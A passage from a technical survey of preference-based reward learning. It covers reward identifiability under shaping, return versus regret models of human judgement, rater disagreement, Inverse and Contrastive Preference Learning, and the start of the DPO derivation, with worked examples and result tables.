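| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Changes to impossible steps; rescaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Payoffs of 1,000 and 0 |

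The result for optimal policies assumes that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. This assumption rules out the all-zero reward, under which the agent would take R as well as L. If the observer has only recorded runs, rewards in states the agent never visits can take any value too small to make a visit worthwhile.

For the same reward, the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies can differ, but either one narrows the reward down to exactly the same class. Two rewards that depend only on the state and action produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar essentially proved the soft-optimal result for discrete choice models in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning in 2021.

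Comparisons of full trajectories are slightly more informative than a policy, because a judge can compare trajectories that begin in different states, while a demonstrator never shows which starting state they prefer. Judges of language models compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons lack this extra information. These comparisons also don't determine how a response's score divides among its tokens. The log-ratio reward in later sections is one such division.

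In theory, comparisons of segments can determine the reward of every possible step. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability $p$, the step's reward must be $\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Experimenters don't show people empty segments, however, and without them, what comparisons can determine depends on segment length. Comparing one-step segments determines every reward up to a shared constant. In the two-step example, two-step segments are full runs, so comparing them can't show whether the reward is for L or for finishing in $s_1$. Skalse's team left open the general effect of limits on segment length.

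### Why mistakes are informative

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less about a reward function than one who makes them in a predictable way. Suppose action L always yields a reward of 1, while action R yields 3 or 0 with equal probability. A perfect judge ranks the three outcomes 3, 1, 0. A reward function that assigns 1.5 instead of 3 to the best outcome gives the same ranking but leads to a different decision. R averages 1.5 under the true reward function, so it is better than L, but it averages only 0.75 under the other, so L is better.

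A Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 would prefer the best outcome to the sure payment in 88.1% of comparisons if the best outcome were worth 3, and in 62.2% if it were worth 1.5. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much the two values differ, which a perfect ranking cannot show because it contains no mistakes. Noiseless comparisons are the only data source in the table that may not be enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment.

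A perfect judge's choices can still reveal how much better one outcome is than another if the questions involve gambles. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0 and a middle outcome is worth 1. A judge who prefers a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes to getting the middle one for certain must value the best at more than 2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory implies that the answers to all such questions determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

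Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy judges depends heavily on knowing the form of the noise and on having many judgements of each pair, which most data sets don't provide. If β is unknown, 88.1% could mean a difference of 2 with β = 1 or a difference of 4 with β = 2.

### Moving to a new environment

If the learner has stored the shaped reward as a table over states and actions, with 1 for taking L and 0 for everything else, the reward produces the wrong behaviour when the successors of L and R are swapped as before. A soft-optimal agent trained on the table still takes L with probability 0.731 instead of the correct 0.269.

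Shaping isn't harmful in itself. When the formula uses the next state, the bonus is for entering $s_1$, whichever action leads there. After the swap, R earns the bonus and L earns nothing, so the probability of L is 0.269, the correct value. The table failed because it recorded the bonus for entering $s_1$ as a bonus for taking L, which always led to $s_1$ in the original environment.

Letting the learned reward depend on the next state creates a different problem, because a policy reveals only the average reward of each action over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that transfer to a new environment can then fail completely. For any numbers assigned to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces exactly the observed policy in the old environment and has those numbers as its expected rewards in the new one.

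For example, suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability and its true reward is always 0. A reward of 12.5 for reaching one state and −12.5 for reaching the other also averages 0. If the first state becomes 90% likely in the new environment, this average rises to 10. The proof generalises this calculation. The old and new averages give two linear equations, which always have a solution when the two sets of probabilities differ.

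The theorem applies to anything that can be computed from a Q-function, including all the policies in the table above. Noisy comparisons of segments would avoid the failure in this example because the judge sees which state came next, so the answers would reveal both rewards. But these comparisons give no information about steps that were impossible in the old environment. The theorem describes a worst case. A learning algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to produce values of 12.5 and −12.5, but the transfer would then depend on that bias and not on the data.

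### Narrowing the possibilities

A new environment can also provide data. Suppose an observer watches the same soft-optimal person before and after the successors of L and R are swapped. Let $a$ be how much more the person values taking L than R for its own sake, and $d$ how much more they value finishing in $s_1$ than in $s_2$. With β = 1, the log odds of L are $a+d=1$ before the swap and $a-d=-1$ after it. So $a=0$ and $d=1$, which shows that the reward is for finishing in $s_1$.

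Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines a reward up to a constant. The two-step example doesn't quite allow this, because a bonus of 5 for finishing in either state would not change behaviour in either version. Skalse's team likewise suggests collecting data from several environments. They prove that two data sources with different ambiguities are more informative together than either alone, but most sources from the same environment have similar ambiguities.

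With only one environment, an observer has to assume something about the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, then $a$ must be 0 and a single environment is enough to find $d$. Kang states that this assumption determines the whole reward up to a constant exactly when only a constant Φ makes $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ the same for every action in each state. The two-step example fails this test because Φ can be 5 in both $s_1$ and $s_2$ and 0 in $s_0$. In 2021, Kim and colleagues found necessary and sufficient conditions for deterministic environments and efficient ways to check them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

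The economists' anchor action is an alternative to this assumption. Kang calls it a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That description fits the original environment, where any choice of anchor leads to the same behaviour, but not one whose transitions have changed.

Another option is to look for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse because a new potential can be added at every step. Their first method finds the reward that changes least often. It starts at the last step, extends a period of constant reward backwards until no constant reward can explain the policy, and then begins another period. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. Their second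 method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. In small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

But simplicity doesn't always determine which reward to choose. In the two-step example, a single reward of 1 for taking L is as sparse as a single reward of 1 for finishing in $s_1$, yet the two lead to opposite predictions after the swap.

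### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers who know the true reward in an experiment want to measure how close a learned reward comes to it. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, since payoffs of 6 and 5 look far from 1 and 0 but lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC in 2020. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

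where the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ come from fixed distributions, with $S$ and $S'$ drawn from the same one. Any potential shaping cancels out of this expression. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms, so rescaling a reward has no effect either.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. In the two-step example, it therefore detects a difference between the original reward and the table that gives 1 for L, because they assign different values to the imaginary step in which L leads to $s_2$. Detecting this difference is useful if the environment may change, but otherwise the difference can never affect behaviour.

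STARC, which Skalse and other colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward with its advantages under a fixed policy, rescales each set of advantages to length 1 and measures the distance between the two sets. Under the policy that chooses L and R equally often, both rewards in the example have advantages of 0.5 for L and −0.5 for R, so the distance is zero. After the swap, the advantages change sign under the true reward but not under the table, so the distance is the largest possible.

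The STARC paper proves that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below. If the distance is small, a policy that does better than another under the learned reward can't do much worse under the true one, relative to the range of possible returns. If it is large, some policies do better than others under the learned reward but much worse under the true one.

### Wrong assumptions about people

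All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour can't establish this either. They describe a policy as what a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, produces from a reward. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. A person who always takes L might be rational and enjoy taking L, hate L and always do what they hate most, or have no preferences and take L out of habit.

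Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour does not reliably identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these three explanations are all nearly as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs only a description of the policy and a few extra words. They argue that the explanation most people would accept, with real desires and specific biases, is probably more complex because it contains more information. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they fail, which can't come from the behaviour itself.

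Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that a parallel argument would apply to physics, where many combinations of laws and initial conditions fit the same history, yet preferring simpler explanations seems to work. If so, the disputed step is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann made plausible but didn't prove.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues took the more practical approach of learning the planner from data. They had to add assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for, such as knowing the true reward for some tasks or assuming that people are close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They concluded that reward learning would still need some knowledge of human biases.

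The impossibility argument shows that inference requires assumptions, but not how accurate they must be. Skalse and Abate find that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the assumption is wrong, as long as the action the person takes most often in each state is the best one. For example, if the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, L appears in 62.2% of runs and the observer infers a difference of 0.5 instead of 1, but still correctly identifies L as the best action.

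The mistake is more serious for the soft-optimal agent with three idle ways to finish in $s_2$, which takes L in only 47.5% of runs. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that R is worth 0.10 more than L, and choose R. An observer who assumes soft optimality has even less room for error, and can safely be wrong about little besides β.

In general, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, because potential shaping leaves the best action unchanged only under the discount factor used to compute it. Suppose a person in the two-step example has γ = 0.5 and the observer assumes γ = 1. The person takes L in 62.2% of runs, so the observer infers that the L run is worth 0.5 more than the R run. One reward that fits gives 0.5 for finishing in $s_1$, 3 for taking R and −3 for finishing in $s_2$. Without discounting, the R run is worth 0. With the person's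 real discount factor, it is worth $3-1.5=1.5$ and the L run is worth 0.25, so R is wrongly rated as the better action.

Rewards are also hard to infer from people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers learners whose average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find the best action by copying the learner's latest choice, but no method can reliably find how much worse the other actions are, because the learner can succeed without ever revealing it. If the learner's choices settle into a Boltzmann-rational pattern, how often they choose each action reveals differences in reward.

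### When raters disagree

A reward model for a language model usually combines answers from many people, and the standard loss treats the answers as if they came from one noisy judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, including the identity of the rater. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less.

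Suppose that 80% of users would be better off by 1 with some other answer, while 20% would be better off by 10 with the answer about grants. The grants answer is better by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ on average. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ relative to the other answer. The data would be identical if the information were worth only 0.1 to the minority, so, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes, no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. According to *The Sign Estimator*, this distortion gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

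Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins must match its actual number, apart from a small correction for regularisation. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an option that wins more often gets a higher score. (This assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often.)

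The ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 50% of raters rank three responses A > B > C, 40% rank them B > C > A, and 10% rank them C > A > B. Then 60% prefer A to B. However, B beats C in 90% of comparisons while A beats C in only 50%, so the fitted reward puts B first. If the data contained only A and B, it would put A first. Voting rules of this kind also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

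Siththaranjan's team proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. The model detected the conflict, and penalising responses with uncertain scores made it much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

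Raters can disagree without having different values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes lasting differences between raters from momentary noise and from forced choices by people with no preference. If 73.1% of raters choose the L run in the two-step example, at least these three explanations are possible.

| Explanation | The same rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
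|---|---|---|
| All raters have the same scores and make random mistakes | 39.3% | 0% |
| 73.1% always prefer L and 26.9% always prefer R | 0% | 0% |
| 46.2% always prefer L and the rest guess | 26.9% | 53.8% |

In all three cases, two different raters disagree 39.3% of the time, so ordinary comparison data can't distinguish the cases. Each calls for a different response, such as averaging out the noise, training personalised models, or asking a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking some raters the same question twice measures the lasting differences, and that allowing people to abstain measures the forced choices. Separating all three causes requires both. They tested the method only on simulated raters, but it requires little extra data collection because only a small part of the data needs repeated questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends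 excluding or downweighting answers from people who have no real preference.

Identifying distinct types of rater requires still richer answers. If half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The pairs also split evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. If each rater judges only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations, although B is everyone's second choice in the first and A is in the second. Asking each rater to rank all three responses would distinguish them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that such three-way preferences are necessary and proposes a way to train a single policy that limits the regret of the worst-served group.

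Judgements of single responses can supply information about rewards that comparisons can't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which can be large for a controversial response. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same factor, leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

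Their solution is to ask whether each response is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, roughly "not bad" and "good". If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard normal curve that match the two proportions of "yes" answers, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84.1% of the time and the second 50% of the time has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. On four data sets whose raters disagreed, the method improved both the reward models and the policies trained on them. Most existing data sets lack labels for whether a response passes each threshold, so Fang and colleagues took them from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The anchors fix the scale of the reward, but that scale depends on what other models label as good.

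## Comparisons as evidence of regret, and learning without a reward network, 2022–2025

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability of a choice but does not specify what the scores measure. Nearly all the methods described so far score a segment by its return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people usually judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it departs from the best available decisions.

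Suppose a traveller on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step until they reach a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so a judge who considers only return would choose at random. But each step away earns −1 and also leaves the traveller one step further from the goal, so the total return is at best 2 lower than that of the best route from the same spot. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the first has a regret of 0.

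For two segments $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the two models without discounting are

$$P_{\text{return}}(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1}r_t-\sum_{\xi_2}r_t\Big),\qquad P_{\text{regret}}(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2)-\text{regret}(\xi_1)\big),$$

$$\text{regret}(\xi)=\sum_{t\in\xi}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)=-\sum_{t\in\xi}A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

In the grid example, the regret model predicts that a judge picks the first clip with probability $\sigma(4)=0.982$. When outcomes are predictable, regret equals the value of the segment's first state, minus the return, minus the value of its last state. A judge who follows this model therefore considers how good the start and end states are, as well as the return. When outcomes are random, regret does not depend on luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the return model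 predicts a preference for the winning clip.

In the two-step example, the models agree about full runs and disagree about single steps.

| Comparison | Return model: probability of choosing the first option | Regret model: probability of choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Full L run or full R run | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Step L or step R | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Finish in $s_1$ or finish in $s_2$ | 0.731 | 0.5 |

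Whether judges follow the return model or the regret model affects how much of the reward their comparisons can identify. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons of short segments can reveal where a reward is given, but they assumed that judges follow the return model. Potential shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so a judge who follows the regret model gives the same answers whether the reward is for L or for finishing in $s_1$. Such comparisons leave the same ambiguity about the reward as a soft-optimal policy does.

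### A delivery game on Mechanical Turk

To find out which model fits people better, Knox's team recruited subjects on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each subject practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The team discarded the answers of anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

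Because the team knew the reward function, they could calculate each clip's return and regret, and only had to fit the reward's scale. On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

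The team then hid the reward function and tried to learn it from the answers. With roughly 18 to 90 training preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the return model did, and with 180 or more, both always led to one. The team had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the return model, which performed worse than a random policy without them.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but it comes from one game with a reward that the experimenters had explained in dollars. The game also had no random outcomes, so people who judged a clip by its result and the van's prospects afterwards would have given the same answers as people who judged the quality of the decisions.

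### Which model identifies the best policies

Knox and colleagues also compared the models in theory. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length always determine the set of optimal policies. This is a weaker requirement than determining the reward itself.

The regret model meets this requirement. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and no segment has negative regret. The judge therefore ranks the optimal segments highest, and the actions in those segments are the optimal actions in each state. The proof uses only the ranking, so it holds for both error-free and noisy judges.

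The return model can fail in three situations:

- If the judge makes no mistakes, the answers may not show whether a gamble is worth taking, as in the previous section.
- If a task can end at different times, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy without changing any comparison between segments of equal length. On the grid, adding 2 to each step turns a cost of 1 into a gain of 1, so the best policy avoids the goal forever.
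- If each segment has only one step, comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, which can affect the best policy.

The regret model does better partly because it relies more on the judge's knowledge. To rank segments by regret, a judge must know which actions are best, including what they will lead to after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible when people have little expertise. Under the return model, the judge needs to evaluate only what the clip shows, and the learner does the planning.

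Fitting a reward under the regret model also takes more computation, because every adjustment to the reward changes $V^*$ and $Q^*$. Knox's team approximated these values by calculating in advance how much of each feature a fixed set of policies would accumulate. For each candidate reward, they then used the highest values any of those policies achieved. This works for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but is difficult to extend to large neural networks.

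### Advantage mistaken for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine why methods that assume people judge by return work so well if people actually judge by regret. They start by noting that both models sum some function $g(s,a)$ over the steps of each segment and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. A program that fits $g$ to people's answers will find the reward if they judge by return and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. Standard methods use $g$ as a reward in either case.

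Treating advantages as rewards is harmless if the estimate is perfect. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so the agent's highest possible return from any state is zero, which it can get only by always taking an optimal action. In the two-step example, it would receive 0 for L, −1 for R and 0 for finishing in either state, and would correctly choose L.

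This learned reward is a potential-shaped version of the true one, with $\Phi=V^*$. It makes reinforcement learning faster, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best, but also unnecessary, since the agent could just pick the action with the highest $g$ in each state. Like the advantages that AIRL's unrestricted version learned, this reward transfers badly.

Estimates of the advantage are rarely perfect, and comparisons of equal-length segments don't show whether its maximum is zero. In the grid example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the program learns 1.5 and −0.5 instead, which fit the comparisons equally well. Each round trip of one step forward and one step back then earns 1, so an agent that treats these numbers as rewards will go back and forth forever. An agent that picks the highest number in each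 state still walks to the goal.

Knox and colleagues found that loops of this kind explained nearly all the failures in their tests. If some loop has a positive total, the agent never ends the task, and if every loop has a negative total, it always does. Either can be a mistake, depending on the task. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, treating $g$ as a reward performed differently from simply picking the action with the highest $g$ only 75 times. The loop rule predicted which method would do better in 73 of those cases, and in the other two both were near-optimal.

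A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each extra step. This pushed the highest learned value in each state towards zero, though not all the way. Many researchers avoid the problem by giving every run the same length. All the preferences in these tests came from a simulated judge that followed the regret model, so the tests show what happens if people judge by regret. The evidence that people do so comes from the earlier study.

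### Changing how people judge

The two studies treat the preference model as a fact about people that researchers have to discover. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked whether researchers could change the model people follow. They taught all subjects in a task the same reward function and varied only how they prepared or questioned the subjects. The table compares the results with those of a control group, in games without random outcomes.

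| Intervention | People per group | Closer to the return model? | Closer to the regret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate return or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach this in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because researchers who could display the return would already know the reward. The others can be used in practice. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements of return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements of regret.

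Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to the second game, possibly because it was tiring. People in that group reported more difficulty concentrating. In the second game, the regret model still fitted the untrained control group better than the return model fitted people trained to use return. This supports the original finding about people's natural tendency.

In a further experiment with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to judge results and future prospects, but the question significantly shifted answers towards regret instead, which suggests that a question's effect is hard to predict.

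These groups were small and the tasks were simple grids, but the results are evidence against assuming a fixed preference model. People with the same goals gave different answers depending on their training and the question they were asked, so an algorithm that assumes one model would infer different rewards from them. Matching the model to the answers is also not always enough. Training people to judge by return made their answers fit the return model better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to worse policies than those learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the return model's identifiability problems.

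They also suggest asking both kinds of question. In the two-step example, a question about immediate outcomes could show that the reward comes from finishing in $s_1$, and a question about decisions could confirm that L is the better action.

### A Q-function in place of the reward network

A separate line of work kept the return model and removed the reward network. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used the inverse soft Bellman operator, which IQ-Learn had applied to demonstrations. Their program fits a Q-function to comparisons by scoring each segment with the rewards that the Q-function implies. The objective is

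$$\min_Q\;-\sum_{\xi_1\succ\xi_2}\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1}r_Q-\sum_{\xi_2}r_Q\Big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big],\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. $V$ must be the value an optimal policy would achieve, so the program alternates between fitting $Q$ to the comparisons and updating $V$ to match the new $Q$. In the version with a KL penalty, $V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)]$, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the recordings. After training, the learned policy is proportional to $\mu(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$.

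The second term is a penalty that keeps the implied rewards small. Comparisons of equal-length segments don't change when the same constant is added to every reward, so they can't determine that constant. With $\gamma=0.99$ in a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every Q-value. Without the penalty, the Q-values can keep growing during training. The table gives scores on four tasks with human preferences, and higher scores are better.

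| Task | Separate reward network | Inverse Preference Learning | The same without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, replayed training data | 70.2 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Walking robot, replayed training data | 68.8 | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Robot arm lifting an object, mixed-skill operators | 90.0 | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Robot arm moving a can, mixed-skill operators | 53.6 | 57.6 | 13.8 |

Hejna and Sadigh count their method as equal or better on six of the eight tasks in this benchmark. It scored higher on two, was within 4% on four, and was clearly worse on two. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. It used about 279,000 parameters, a fifth fewer than the version with a simple reward network and less than a tenth as many as a method whose reward model is a large transformer. The main drawback is that training was sometimes unstable,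 because the implied reward and the policy both change throughout.

The method reaches a similar answer more efficiently. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, when Q-values are stored in a table, it converges to the optimal policy for the same reward that an explicit reward model with the same penalty would find. The method doesn't reduce the ambiguity in the data. If judges compare only full runs in the two-step example, a very small penalty divides the reward difference between the routes evenly across the two steps, as in IQ-Learn, so the learned reward doesn't transfer to the rewired version.

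### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Under the regret model, even the Q-function is unnecessary. For a soft-optimal policy, the advantage of an action is β times the log of its probability, as the first section showed. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, substituted this into the regret model. A segment's negative regret becomes a sum of log-probabilities, and the loss contains only the policy:

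$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\sum_{\xi_1\succ\xi_2}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\xi_1}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\beta\sum_{\xi_2}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. It is ordinary supervised learning, without trial and error or a model of the environment. If a judge in the two-step example prefers step L to step R 73.1% of the time, the loss with β = 1 is lowest when $\log\pi(\mathrm{L})-\log\pi(\mathrm{R})=1$, which gives L its soft-optimal probability of 0.731.

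Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model recover the soft-optimal policy exactly. They also prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward, whatever the amount of data. The second guarantee is weak because every policy is soft-optimal when its own log-probabilities are used as the reward (the trivial estimator).

Because probabilities must sum to one, the problem of an arbitrary constant does not arise, but limited data can still leave the policy underdetermined. Suppose a state has three actions and the comparisons show only that the first two are equally good. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one with 10%, 10% and 80%, although nobody has judged the third action. Multiplying the rejected segment's score by a factor between 0 and 1 addresses this. With β = 1 and a factor of 0.5, the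 loss per comparison is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

Hejna's team tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. They compared it with fitting a reward network and then running offline reinforcement learning. The success rates below are averages over the six tasks.

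| Data | Reward network, then reinforcement learning | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 segments, every pair compared, robot's state as input | 56% | 67% |
| 2,500 segments, every pair compared, images as input | 61% | 65% |
| 20,000 segments, 10,000 comparisons, robot's state as input | 63% | 68% |
| 20,000 segments, 10,000 comparisons, images as input | 65% | 65% |

With images, training took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. The advantage in success rates was largest when each segment appeared in many comparisons.

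These tests used labels simulated with the regret model, so they show that the algorithm works when its assumption holds. The method was also tested on four walking and hopping tasks with 100 or 500 human preferences each. It scored higher than the reward-network method on three (109 to 89 on one) but much lower on the fourth (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for the fourth came from one person following a planned set of rules, which may not have resembled regret. For the human-label tests, they also trained a separate network to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs.

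The two-step example shows why a wrong assumption can be costly here. Suppose judges compare only single steps, L with R and finishing in $s_1$ with finishing in $s_2$. With β = 1 and unlimited answers, the learned probability of L is:

| How people judge | Method that assumes return | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| By return | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| By regret | 0.731 | 0.731 |

A judge who follows the return model is indifferent between L and R, because neither step gives any reward. The judge prefers finishing in $s_1$, but Contrastive Preference Learning cannot learn from that preference, because "finish" is the only action there and so always has a probability of 1. A method that learns a reward can, because it plans ahead from L to the reward in $s_1$. Assuming return is therefore safer in this example, although it risks the errors Knox's team found about when to end a task.

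Contrastive Preference Learning is closely related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models introduced the same year. If training penalises departures from a reference policy, the soft advantage becomes $\beta\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$, and the loss compares sums of these log ratios. Hejna and colleagues describe this version as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on it, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses negative regret to score a language model's responses.

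DPO covers the case where each segment is one action, such as a whole response, and both responses answer the same prompt. The advantage of a response is then its reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses share that value, so it cancels, and the regret and return models predict the same choices. Inverse Preference Learning also reduces to DPO in this case, even though it starts from the return model. Developers can therefore use DPO for single responses without deciding whether people judge by return or by regret. The two models can differ in a conversation with several turns.

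## Direct preference optimisation and the log-ratio reward, 2023–2024

Reward-then-RL was hard to run because it trains a reward model and a policy separately, and the policy has to generate new responses throughout the second stage. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were struggling to reproduce the method with open-source tools in May 2023. That month, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single classification loss could optimise the same objective. DPO needs no separate reward model because the reward can be computed from the policy.

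### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so for a prompt $x$ both terms fit into one expectation:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the log of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the logarithm:

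$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\Big].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but the denominator does not generally sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives a distribution $\pi^*$:

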